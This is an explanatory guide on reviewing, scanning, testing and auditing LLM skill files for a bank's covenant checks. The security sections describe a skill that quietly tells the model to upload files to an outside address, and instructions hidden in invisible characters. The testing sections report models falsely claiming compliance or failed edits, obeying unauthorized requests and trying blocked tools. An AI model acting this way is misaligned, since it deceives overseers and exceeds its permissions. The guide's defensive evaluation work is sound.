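| House style, moderate volume | Skill file | The style rules, and a sample of memos against them | Whether the next memo will follow the rules |
| House style, very high volume | Weights | The training memos, and output from before and after training | What else the training changed |

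A senior lender's judgment about when to waive a borrower's breach doesn't fit in an instruction file, program code or the weights. Training on past waivers might teach the model to imitate that judgment, along with any favoritism in those decisions, and an auditor would struggle to separate the two. It is safer to have the code report the breach and leave the waiver to the lender, who can write down the reason.

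## Reviewing and approving an instruction file

Before a skill file goes into use, someone has to read it, compare it with the firm's policy, and decide whether to approve it, ask for changes or reject it. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, includes a table of risks, an eight-step security checklist and a rule that authors should not review their own skills. The checklist does not cover whether the covenant file's definition of earnings matches the bank's credit policy, so a regulated firm has to add its own policy checks.

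A bank could divide the work like this:

1. The author submits the whole folder, with a note of the policy paragraph behind each instruction.
2. A domain expert, here a credit officer, compares the instructions with the policy and with normal practice.
3. A compliance officer checks what the file may be used for, who approved the policy behind it, and where a person must step in.
4. A security officer checks the scripts, the network access and any hidden instructions.
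5. Someone other than the author publishes exactly the version that all three approved.

If the file comes from outside the bank, the security officer should review it first, because the expert may want to run it. If one reviewer asks for a change, the others need to see the new version. For example, deleting a web link for security reasons might also delete the definition that the credit officer relied on.

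### What the domain expert checks

Suppose J. Marsh never made the March 3 edit, and the original covenant file comes up for review in April 2026. Its second instruction is "Use earnings as reported." The credit officer knows that the committee decided in February to leave out one-off gains, and sends the file back. The borrower in the earlier example would pass at 3.36 under the file but breach at 3.65 under the policy. The officer can catch the error without running anything, by comparing the instruction with the policy.

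Omissions are harder to catch than wrong instructions. The same file has no instruction to check whether the borrower's signed agreement has its own definition of earnings. The omission doesn't make any line wrong, so the officer will notice it only if they remember that agreements define earnings differently.

The bank can't count on the model to fill such gaps. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, 28% of the calculation errors came from a lack of professional judgment, meaning that the agent didn't follow a standard practice that a human expert would apply by default. The stronger agents made far fewer errors in building the spreadsheets, but not fewer errors of judgment. It is therefore useful for a reviewer to ask what a new analyst would still need to be told after reading the skill file.

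The expert also needs to know what the file expects and what it should produce. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, searched 878 public cybersecurity skills for four kinds of information:

| Information for the reader | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| The evidence, inputs or tools the skill needs | 92.1% |
| The result to expect | 63.0% |
| Where the skill does and doesn't apply | 51.4% |
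| An example | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

The search matched headings and key phrases, and Wen didn't check the matches against a human reading, so the percentages are approximate. They also don't show whether anyone understood the files. Of six skills for analyzing network traffic that were examined more closely, only one included a sample of its output. Readers of the other five generally had to look in the code for details such as which command to type or which fields the report would contain, and a credit officer is unlikely to do that.

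The covenant file names its input, the latest annual accounts, but contains no limits on its use and no example. The officer could ask the author to add an example that anyone can check with a calculator, such as net debt of 84 million, reported earnings of 25 million and a one-off gain of 2 million, with an expected answer of "3.65, breach".

### Scope, approvals and contract-like files

The compliance officer has different questions: which borrowers the file covers, who approved the policy it applies, and whether a breach verdict can reach a borrower before a person has looked at it. The original covenant file contains none of this information.

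Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, proposes organizing a skill file like a contract, with up to fourteen standard headings. An empty or missing heading is then easy to notice. Five of the headings, filled in for the covenant file, might look like this:

```
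## When to use
Loans to companies. Not property loans or loans to individuals.
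## Permissions
Read the borrower's accounts. Do not write to the loan system.
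## Human gates
A credit officer confirms every breach before anyone
contacts the borrower.
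## Evidence
Quote the passage in the accounts for each one-off gain.
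## Handoff
If the loan agreement defines earnings, stop and refer the case.
```

Liu rewrote eight public skills in this form and had six models carry out 48 invented tasks with each version. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged all the answers, including their own. They found critical errors in 8.3% of cases with the original files and 1.3% with the rewritten ones. No human expert scored the answers, and the rewritten files may have done better only because they contained more information.

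A separate experiment compared contract-like files with plain ones that contained similar information without the headings. The contract-like version scored slightly higher on six of eight models and slightly lower on the other two. So most of the benefit to the model probably comes from writing the boundaries down, and the headings mainly help the reviewer.

The headings also don't enforce anything. In a simulation where the software always blocked high-risk tools, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to use them four times with the contract-like files and twice with no skill file. If the compliance officer wants "do not write to the loan system" to be enforced, someone has to remove the tool's write access.

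### Anthropic's security checklist, applied to the covenant file

Anthropic rates scripts, network access, stored passwords, connections to outside tools, and instructions to evade safety rules as high concerns. It rates access to files outside the skill's folder and instructions to run commands as medium. The covenant file therefore gets a high rating because of ratio.py, a script that only divides one number by another, while the file's outdated definition of earnings gets no rating. The ratings cover harm to the firm's systems and data, so the bank needs its own rating for harm to borrowers. Any file that can lead to a breach verdict would presumably be rated high on that scale.

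The security officer would then go through the eight steps:

1. Read everything in the folder, which here means SKILL.md, definitions.md and ratio.py.
2. Run the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do damage. Given 84 and 23, it should return 3.65 and do nothing else.
3. Look for instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions from the user, or behave differently for particular inputs.
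4. Search for web addresses and network commands. A script that divides two numbers needs neither.
5. Check that no file contains a password or an access key.
6. List every command and tool that the model is supposed to use, and consider them together. Reading files is harmless enough until the same skill can also send data over a network.
7. Confirm that any web address leads where it should.
8. Look for instructions to read sensitive data and then send it out, save it somewhere or encode it.

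The third and eighth steps require reading ordinary prose, which can contain an attack that needs no script. For example, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for summarizing spreadsheets whose last step tells the model to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The officer should also read the raw text, since comments and invisible characters can hide instructions from someone viewing the formatted page.

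People trained to review code may check a skill's scripts and miss risks in its instructions. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes two cybersecurity courses in which students inspected three skills. The scripts were all harmless, and the risks were in the instructions or settings. One skill, for example, told the model to treat follow-up actions as already approved unless they were obviously unrelated. Students who found nothing wrong with the script tended to conclude that the skill was safe. In a survey before the class, only one of 11 respondents mentioned reading a skill's instructions. The researchers didn't collect the students' worksheets, so we don't know how many risks they missed, and professionals might do better.

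The officer also can't tell from reading a file what a link in it will lead to next month. If definitions.md were replaced by a link to a web page, the officer would be approving an address whose contents somebody else could change. Destefanis raises this problem about any skill that fetches outside material. It is safer to copy the text into the folder and review it there.

### How well scanners find malicious skills

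Scanners are programs that automatically check a skill for malicious content. Some apply fixed rules, and others also use a language model to judge what the skill does. Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows some of the results.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engine used by ClawHub, a public site for sharing skills (rules only) | 92.6% | 0% |
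| Cisco's skill-scanner (rules only) | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with the model Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector with GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Fixed rules do worst when an attack is written in plain language. On one set of skills where the attacks were written this way, the Cisco scanner's rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills, and adding Qwen3.6 raised this to 96.8%. A bank that scans instruction files should therefore use a scanner that includes a language model.

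Even skill-vetter, the best overall performer, would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 submitted files were malicious, it would catch about nine of them and block about 62 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in eight would be real. Across three language models, it missed malicious skills 177 times, and in 151 of those cases it had detected the suspicious behavior but dismissed it. The security officer should therefore read the scanner's list of findings as well as its verdict.

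Yang and colleagues left out skills that had a legitimate purpose but could still do harm. An honest employee's mistake would fall into that group, so a bank can't use the miss rates to judge how well scanners catch such mistakes.

### Where Anthropic's own scanning doesn't apply

Anthropic scans skills for Enterprise plan customers and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. Its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains that the scan is meant to catch skills built to misuse their access. It won't catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious, so the outdated covenant file would pass.

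Several kinds of files and customers get no scan:

- files that a firm uploads through the API, the interface that lets its own software use Claude
- skills that were already in the organization when it turned scanning on
- skills that users create with Claude
- organizations set up for HIPAA (the US law on the privacy of health information), for zero data retention (an arrangement under which the vendor doesn't keep the customer's data), or with their own encryption keys.

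The last group is likely to include many hospitals and some of the most careful banks. When a hospital applies the HIPAA settings to Claude Code and Cowork, two of Anthropic's tools for carrying out tasks, skills are off by default. An administrator can turn them on, but Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* warns that they aren't covered by the business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires with a vendor that handles patient data.

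A firm without Anthropic's scan can run a scanner on its own machines. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) built one around a small language model for firms that can't send files to an outside service. On real skills from public sites, it missed 26.3% of the 157 labeled malicious and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. Yang and colleagues re-examined the same 157 and judged only 95 to be clearly malicious, so some of the skills the scanner missed may not be clearly malicious.

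### Who can publish without a review

Anthropic's publishing system is a decent basis for approval if the firm selects "Requires review". The reviewer then sees every file, the scan result if there is one, and the changes since the last published version. The approval covers one fixed version, so the author's later edits need a new approval.

But according to Anthropic's guide as of November 2026, administrators' own submissions still skip this review and go straight into the organization's library, after a scan if scanning is on. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice that authors should not be their own reviewers. If J. Marsh had administrator rights, the March 3 edit could have reached every analyst without a second person reading it. The bank can prevent this by not giving those rights to people who write skills, and by requiring a second person's approval in its version control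 software before anyone publishes.

The default publishing policy also needs attention. For Enterprise customers with scanning on, the default is "Open", which lets a skill into the library without an administrator's approval if it passes a scan for malicious content. The default for customers without scanning is "Requires review".

Colleagues can also share skills directly with each other without approval, if the firm allows it. Recipients automatically get each new version the author saves. The audit log records who shared a skill with whom, but not the skill's contents, so an auditor could see that an analyst had shared a covenant file with colleagues but not how the file defined earnings.

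### Two approved files that disagree

Suppose the author corrects the covenant file and all three reviewers approve it. The bank also has a skill for writing one-page borrower summaries, which contains the instruction "Earnings means earnings as reported, so that the summary matches the published accounts." That rule is sensible for a summary, and another credit officer approved it last year.

An analyst now asks for a borrower summary and a covenant test in one request. The model loads both files, writes earnings of 25 million in the summary, and may use that figure in the ratio. If it does, the borrower passes a test it should fail. Each reviewer approved a correct file, and neither could have found the problem by reading that file alone.

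Contradictions are common even inside a single skill. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,182 confirmed contradictions in 575 skills. Among a group of skills that people had written and reviewed for a benchmark, 64.4% contained at least one. One charting skill, for instance, named both version 6 and version 7.9.0 of the same software library. The researchers built 49 tasks around such contradictions, and the three models they tested failed by following the faulty content in 30%, 24% and 12% of runs. A contradiction therefore does not always cause a failure, and the risk depends on the model.

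Software can find many of these. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a skill's stated behavior with what it does. On 633 skills, the program caught 89% of the inconsistent ones, and 87% of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. But it examines one package at a time, so it wouldn't compare the covenant file with the summary file. A model can use several skills in one task, yet most security scanners also examine them one at a time (*Scan Before You Install*, 2026).

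The bank can address this with little effort. Anthropic advises firms to keep a register of their skills, listing each one's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest test results. The bank could add a column for the terms each file defines, and have the credit officer look up "earnings", "profit" and similar words there before approving a new file. It could also require different names for different measures, such as "reported earnings" and "covenant earnings", and test the two skills together.

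### Whether expert reviewers find the errors

The case for expert review depends on experts noticing the mistakes in the files they read. No published experiment appears to have tested this by planting errors in instruction files and counting how many experts find. Researchers have used the method on other material. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent on tasks that sometimes involved a silent defect, and *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes giving eight machine-learning researchers an AI-generated paper with inserted errors.

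The closest evidence on skill files is about people revising them. In *SKILLLENS*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with relevant experience to diagnose and improve a web-search skill. Half used a tool that linked each revision to its results on individual cases, and the other half worked from tables, raw records and a chat assistant. Several people in the second group kept a revision because it fixed the case they were looking at, although a wider pattern of errors remained. A credit officer could make the same mistake by checking a corrected covenant file only against the borrower whose case revealed the fault.

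Language models may be able to help with reading instruction files. For *VADE* (2026), experts reviewed test problems for AI agents, including 50 in finance, and found substantive faults in five of the finance problems. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each flagged the same five. Claude also flagged nine others and GPT-6 seven, which the human review didn't confirm. At that rate, an expert could check a model's flags in much less time than reading everything closely would take. However, nobody had planted the faults, so there is no way to know how many the experts and the models both missed. The texts were also test problems, not skill files.

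A bank could run the missing experiment on its own staff. Over a few months, it might plant 20 errors in files awaiting review, without telling the reviewers which files, and count how many they catch. Some should be wrong instructions, and others should be omissions or conflicts with another file, which reviewers probably find less often. If they caught 12, the measured detection rate would be 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Whoever planted the errors would have to keep a list and remove any that reviewers missed before the files went into use.

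## Testing whether the model follows the approved file

A correct answer doesn't show that the model followed the approved file. Suppose a bank approves a covenant file that matches its policy exactly. An analyst asks for a covenant test, and the system correctly reports a ratio of 3.65 and a breach. The model may not have opened the file. Even if it did, it may have left out the one-off gain only because lenders often do, in which case it would have done the same if the file had contained the opposite instruction.

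### Whether the model opens the file

A bank can measure the trigger rate, the share of requests for which the model opens SKILL.md, by sending many requests and checking the command log. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 79 real skills and 177 tasks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 96.6%, while four other models did so in 32% to 45%. In OpenAI's Codex harness, those four rose to between 65% and 71%, while Opus 4.7 fell to 83.6%. Because a trigger rate applies to one model in one harness, the bank has to measure it in its own system. Even at 97.2%, a bank that runs 5,000 covenant tests a year would run about 140 of them without the file.

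Installing more skills makes missed triggers more common. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-weight models on tasks from SkillsBench, keeping the relevant skills installed and adding unrelated ones. The models opened 73.6% of the relevant skills with no additions. With 1,000 additions they opened 27.4%, and in about half the runs they opened no skill at all. When asked only to pick skills from the full list, without doing the task, the same models picked 73.9% of the right ones. So they could usually recognize the relevant skills but often failed to look for them while doing a task.

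A bank is unlikely to give one assistant 1,000 skills. Anthropic allows at most 20 per request through its API and advises firms to group skills by role. But Han and colleagues saw the main drop when a library grew from one skill to ten, especially in weaker models.

The answers may look fine even when the model doesn't open the relevant files. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.6, Liu and colleagues found that the share of relevant skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9% when they added 1,000 unrelated ones. The share of tasks it could solve within three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A correct covenant verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model read the covenant file.

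The wording of a skill's description also affects routing. *SkillSeam* (2026) reports that routing conflicts between skills rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30 when bland descriptions replaced ones with a clear yes-or-no condition for loading, while accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. In a separate comparison, adding notes on what each skill was not for lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 85.7%. "Use when a user supplies a borrower's accounts and asks about a debt limit" is probably a better description than "Helps with covenants, not property loans".

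A model can also open a skill file when it shouldn't. For example, an analyst who asks for a paragraph explaining covenants to a new colleague doesn't need the model to open a file on checking for breaches. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that touched on a skill's subject but didn't call for its procedure. The models that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to open them more often on these tasks too.

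The bank can avoid missed triggers by having its own software insert the whole file into every covenant request. When Han and colleagues preloaded skills this way, the models recognized the relevant skill more often. But in the runs where a model used the skill both with and without preloading, preloading made little difference to how well it followed the instructions.

### Whether the model obeys what it has read

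For the strongest models, opening the file is easier than following it. In runs where a model opened the skill, no model in either harness met more than about 64% of the skill's requirements on average. Han and colleagues kept only requirements that a strong model would miss without reading the skill, so the figure would be higher for ordinary instructions. But a bank's own definition of earnings is the kind of requirement they kept.

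A model that follows only part of a procedure can do worse than one given no procedure. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that used a skill with runs of the same model and task without skills. When the model followed the skill poorly, it completed less of the task than it did without one. It would start using a prescribed tool or format and then not follow through.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) is probably the published test closest to a bank's situation. It has 65 office tasks in finance, insurance, medical billing, logistics and human resources, each with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The thresholds and named approvers change from task to task, so a model can't rely on a policy it has seen before. A program checks about 13 criteria per task, including whether the model did anything the handbook prohibited.

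The best of 30 configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of runs. Most configurations of the leading models stayed below 25%. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the best scores, so many failures came down to a single broken rule in otherwise complete work. Panavas and colleagues saw the same mistakes in many different models:

- carrying out a plausible request from someone who had no authority to make it
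- running a required check and then acting against its result
- losing the details of a rule during a long task
- reporting compliance that the model hadn't achieved.

Because of the last of these, an auditor shouldn't accept the model's own statement that it followed the file. A handbook is much longer than a page of covenant instructions, and newer models may do better. But a covenant request can also involve a hundred pages of accounts and several skills at once.

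The number of rules matters as well as the number of pages. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) had five models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, the share of essays that obeyed all of them had fallen to zero, whatever the format of the list. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well models apply a policy that comes with the request. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2% on the main rule-matching score, and nearly all the models did worse once the rules had exceptions and conditions.

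Kutomanov (2026) reviews earlier studies of this kind in *Instruction Capacity* and warns that results can depend on how the answers are scored. In one study that gave models ten instructions at once, a second model acting as judge found that 65.7% of answers obeyed all ten, while a program found that only 21.3% did. The bank should use a program to score answers wherever it can, and a covenant ratio is easy for a program to check.

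### When the verdict doesn't depend on the rule

A model's answers can be fully consistent with a file that did not influence them. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) looked for this in compliance checks in *Verdict Without the Rule*. They gave five models a rule and a case description, and asked for a verdict of "Compliant" or "Non-compliant". The cases covered 20 domains, including data protection, money laundering, US health privacy and online platform policies, with up to 200 cases in each.

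They then kept the case the same and altered the rule in three ways. They deleted it, swapped it for a rule from another domain, or reversed it by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". (They skipped the reversal if a rule contained neither word.) Each test scores 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't, and rule sensitivity is the average score:

rule sensitivity = changed verdicts ÷ altered tests

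A model that guessed at random would score about 50%, and even a high score doesn't prove understanding. The table shows accuracy with and without the rule, and how often each alteration changed the verdict.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with the rule deleted | Changed by deletion | Changed by swap | Changed by reversal | Rule sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
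| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The four general-purpose models were right about nine times in ten with a rule and almost as often without one. Two of them did slightly better without it. Llama-Guard is a safety filter with its own fixed list of harms, and the researchers had to put the rules into a slot meant for that list. Its output was "compliant" almost every time, so its low score mainly shows that it was unsuited to this test.

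The other four could have an innocent explanation. Most people wouldn't need to look up the rule to call it a violation when a company sells its customers' medical records without asking them. The model may also recognize such a violation without the rule. If so, the rule is unnecessary for that case, and the low score isn't a sign of disobedience.

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether models follow a rule by picking out the cases where a model was right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had only 94 to 187 such cases out of almost 4,000. In these cases, swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts and 100% of Llama-Guard's. They conclude that models follow the rule closely when it decides the answer.

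That reply is weaker than it looks because the researchers had selected cases in which the verdict had already changed once, so a high rate was likely anyway. They calculated how often the verdicts would have differed if each model's original and new answers had been paired at random. The result was 67% to 72% for the general-purpose models and 100% for Llama-Guard. Only Llama-3.1-8B's actual rate was clearly above its random-pairing rate. Reversing the rule on these cases changed just 33% to 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, though this is based on 31 to 53 cases per model.

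Another limit of the study is that all five models were open ones that the researchers ran on their own machines, and the largest is well behind the commercial models a bank would use. The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, about 50 words. If the important clause came later, it was never in the prompt, so it had no influence for deleting the rule to remove. "Use earnings as reported, minus any one-off gains" would fit easily, but many paragraphs of a credit policy wouldn't.

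The type of task also makes a large difference. On ContractNLI, a set of questions about whether a statement follows from a contract, Llama-3.3-70B had a rule sensitivity of 31.8% and was right 78.6% of the time. Covenant tests are closer to this than to stories about data breaches, so the 8.1% in the table is a poor estimate for the bank's own tool.

As a remedy, Sadhu and colleagues had models quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict, but no model improved significantly. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.8 points of accuracy on the cases where verdicts had seemed least sensitive to the rule. The new prompt also supplied the full text of the rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quoting. A quotation helps a reviewer check the clause, but it isn't evidence that the clause produced the verdict.

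They also took a measurement inside the four general-purpose models that tends to differ between compliant and non-compliant cases. Altering the rule moved it by only 13% to 23% of its usual size, though the rule may have affected other parts of the model. A customer of a commercial model can't take this measurement, but the bank can count changed verdicts without access to the weights.

### Side effects of layout and wording

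A file's structure can change what the model does with it. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) prepared two versions of the skills for 82 tasks. One put everything in a single file, and the other had a short main file that pointed to reference documents. They checked that both versions contained the same knowledge, then had GPT-5.4 attempt each task five times with each version.

With the split version, the model used an average of 3.85 of a skill's files per run, compared with 1.18 without the split. It passed 189 of 410 runs, up from 172. This gain of 4.1 percentage points is within the margin of error of 6.0, so the layout may have made no difference to overall success. It seems to have affected particular tasks, although five attempts per task is a small sample. Passes rose from zero to five on a programming task and fell from five to three on a task that required an exact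 figure for a planet's orbit.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a single file may suit work that depends on exact numerical limits, because a model is then less likely to miss one. The covenant file keeps its definition of earnings in a separate document, so the bank might try moving the definition into SKILL.md. That edit would need a new round of tests, though reviewers could easily approve it without much thought because it doesn't change the policy's wording.

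An instruction can also do harm because the model follows it. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions to make the model less wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more detail, 100 words in a final response. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had tested the change for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it ran.

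Users had been complaining about quality since March, mostly because of two earlier changes. While investigating, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on April 20. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to those instructions and still tests the effect of individual lines.

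If the bank adds "keep the memo under 100 words" to the covenant file, the model may comply by leaving out a one-off gain. A reviewer would have little reason to object to a request for shorter answers, so the bank should rerun the earnings tests even when an edit concerns only style.

### How many test cases are enough

Anthropic's guide for enterprises tells firms to require three to five representative queries for each skill, covering requests that should trigger it, requests that should not, and ambiguous ones. The guide also lists five things to evaluate, including whether the model follows the instructions and whether the new skill disrupts others. Five queries may test some of these only once.

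Suppose the model passes all *n* tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five tests this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45. The last column is the same rate multiplied by the bank's 5,000 covenant tests a year.

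| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 5,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3,160 |
| 5 | 45% | 2,250 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 240 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 |

A file could pass the vendor's minimum and still fail on almost half of real requests. Five queries are worth running as a first check, because they have a 97% chance of revealing a fault that affects half of all requests. That chance falls to 23% for a fault that affects one request in twenty.

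The figure of 60 has a precedent in *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a plan for measuring how often programming agents open the right skill. Before the main experiment, a skill has to trigger in all 60 runs, which shows a trigger rate above 95% at 95% confidence. Lee, Lulla and colleagues haven't published results yet.

If the model fails one of 300 test cases, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6%, and the bank can decide whether that is acceptable. This estimate assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of real requests. Testing the same borrower 300 times would show how consistently the model handles that borrower, but not how it handles a borrower whose gain is in a footnote.

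### A test plan for the covenant file

The bank can now plan its tests of the version approved on March 3, whose second instruction is "Use earnings as reported, minus any one-off gains." The bank should score the ratio as well as the verdict, because some borrowers pass whether or not the model subtracts the gain.

For the borrower with net debt of 84 million and reported earnings of 25 million, suppose reported earnings in the two previous years were 21 million and 20 million. The three-year average is 22 million. Each version of the instruction then leads to a different ratio:

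| Second instruction | Earnings, in millions | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | 23 | 3.65, breach |
| Reversed: "Use earnings as reported, including any one-off gains" | 25 | 3.36, pass |
| Swapped: "Use average reported earnings over the last three years" | 22 | 3.82, breach |
| Deleted | No instruction | 3.36 or 3.65, depending on the model's habits |

The approved and swapped versions both lead to a breach, so a test that recorded only verdicts would not distinguish them. The bank also has to make each change in definitions.md, or the model could find the approved definition there. It should make all these changes in a test copy that no analyst can use. If the bank has moved the subtraction into code, it can instead alter the definition of a one-off gain and check the model's list of gains.

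The full plan might look like this:

| Test | Runs | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary covenant requests | 300 | The log shows no sign that the model opened the file, or the ratio is wrong |
| Related requests that don't need the file | 60 | The model opens the file |
| Earnings rule reversed | 60 | The ratio doesn't include the gain |
| Earnings rule swapped | 60 | The ratio doesn't use the three-year average |
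| Earnings rule deleted | 60 | None; record how often the model still subtracts the gain |
| Request that also needs the borrower-summary file | 60 | The covenant ratio uses the summary's definition of earnings |
| Note in the loan folder that contradicts the file | 60 | The model follows the note |

The 300 ordinary requests should use wording that analysts have typed, including vague questions such as "Is this borrower all right?" The bank should run them with every skill the analysts have installed. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, describes a case study of 38 combinations of task and model in which every skill had helped. When the researchers expanded the skill sets to 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 points. To check whether other skills caused the failures, the bank can rerun the failed requests with only the covenant file installed.

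The deletion test has no pass mark because the model's default behavior may be reasonable. Suppose it still subtracts the gain in 50 of 60 runs without the instruction. Most of the correct ratios in the ordinary tests would then have come out the same without that line, so the bank can learn little from them about whether the model follows it. The reversal test is more useful here because the model can pass only by departing from its default. If it passes the ordinary tests but keeps subtracting the gain after the reversal, its default matches the bank's current policy, but it may not follow a new definition when the credit committee next changes it.

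Ten runs of each version would be too few. Lee and colleagues calculate that two sets of ten runs differ significantly only when their rates are at least 40 percentage points apart. With 60 runs in each set, there is an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference from a starting rate of 50%.

In the test with two skills, the summary should give earnings of 25 million and the covenant ratio should still be 3.65. For the contradictory note, the bank could add to the loan folder an email in which a sales manager asks for reported earnings "just this once". Panavas and colleagues found that models often complied with such requests. The covenant file has no instruction on who may grant exceptions, so a failure here might reflect that omission. The credit officer should add the instruction before the bank blames the model.

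The plan requires 660 runs. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, a short programming task with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code cost about 15 cents, so at that rate the total would be about $100. Runs that read full sets of accounts would cost more, but the credit officers' time is likely to be the larger expense. A program can save some of that time by generating accounts with known gains and calculating the right ratio for each. Some of the 300 should still be real accounts in which an officer has marked the gains, because invented ones are usually tidier.

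When a version fails, the author will edit the file and test it again. A file that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 tests in a row. If the author tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 38%. Lee and colleagues plan to run 60 new trials once a skill has passed their entry test, and use only those as the baseline for later comparisons. The bank should likewise test the version it chooses on new borrowers before approving it.

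## Recording which file and which model produced an output

An auditor who tests a bank's covenant file in March may be unable to explain a verdict from the previous December, even if the file passes every test. The bank may since have edited the file, changed models or lost the accounts that the analyst uploaded. To reconstruct the decision, the auditor needs a record that the bank's software made when the request ran.

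Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital with the same problem, where doctors use an assistant that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans. Several months after launch, safety staff notice a cluster of patients with late follow-up on abnormal test results, and many of the notes began as the assistant's drafts. The investigators want to know which version and template were in use, and how often doctors accepted a draft almost unedited. If the hospital kept only the signed notes, it can't tell whether the assistant left out the follow-up or the doctor deleted it. In their mortgage example, the bank released its assistant to some customers before others, so its records also have to show which customers had access and when.

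### One complete record

A full record of one covenant test might look like this. The names and codes are fictional, and the codes are shortened.

```
RECORD CT-004117
Time          1 December 2026, 10:42 UTC
Requested by  T. Alvarez, analyst
Request       "Is borrower 5512 within its debt covenant?"

The record for this output lists the skill testing-debt-covenants, pinned to version `skver_01Hk...`. Its checksum, `c47a...`, matches the copy that credit, compliance and security approved on 3 March 2026. The only other skill listed is pdf, pinned to version 20251013. The model requested and the model that answered were both `claude-opus-5-5`. The output limit was 4,096 tokens, effort was set to high, and the standing instructions were version 14, with checksum `08be...`.

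Documents     2025 annual accounts, checksum e91d...
Tool calls    1. read SKILL.md
              2. read references/definitions.md
              3. read accounts, pages 38-44
              4. ran scripts/ratio.py 84 23; result 3.65
Output        3.65, breach. One-off gain: 2 million,
              sale of office, accounts page 42.
              Full memo stored, checksum 77f0...

Sign-off      R. Osei, credit officer, 2 December 2026:
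              breach confirmed against accounts, page 42

Previous record's hash   5b1e...
This record's hash       a3c6...
```

A checksum is a hash of a file, so any edit to the file changes the checksum. With the version and checksum, the auditor can find the exact wording the bank supplied. The tool calls show that the model opened the file and the definitions, and that it passed earnings of 23 million to the script. The page reference lets the auditor check the gain in the accounts.

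The record also shows that nobody checked whether the loan agreement has its own definition of earnings. The agreement isn't among the documents, and R. Osei confirmed the breach against the accounts alone, so the auditor should ask to see the agreement.

The bank has to store the output itself, because running the same request again may produce a different answer. It should also log what each tool did. In *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents revise companies' filings to answer the concerns of a simulated regulator. An agent proposes an edit, and the surrounding software applies it only if the passage to replace occurs exactly once in the draft. The software records whether it made the change, since an agent can report that an edit was made when it failed.

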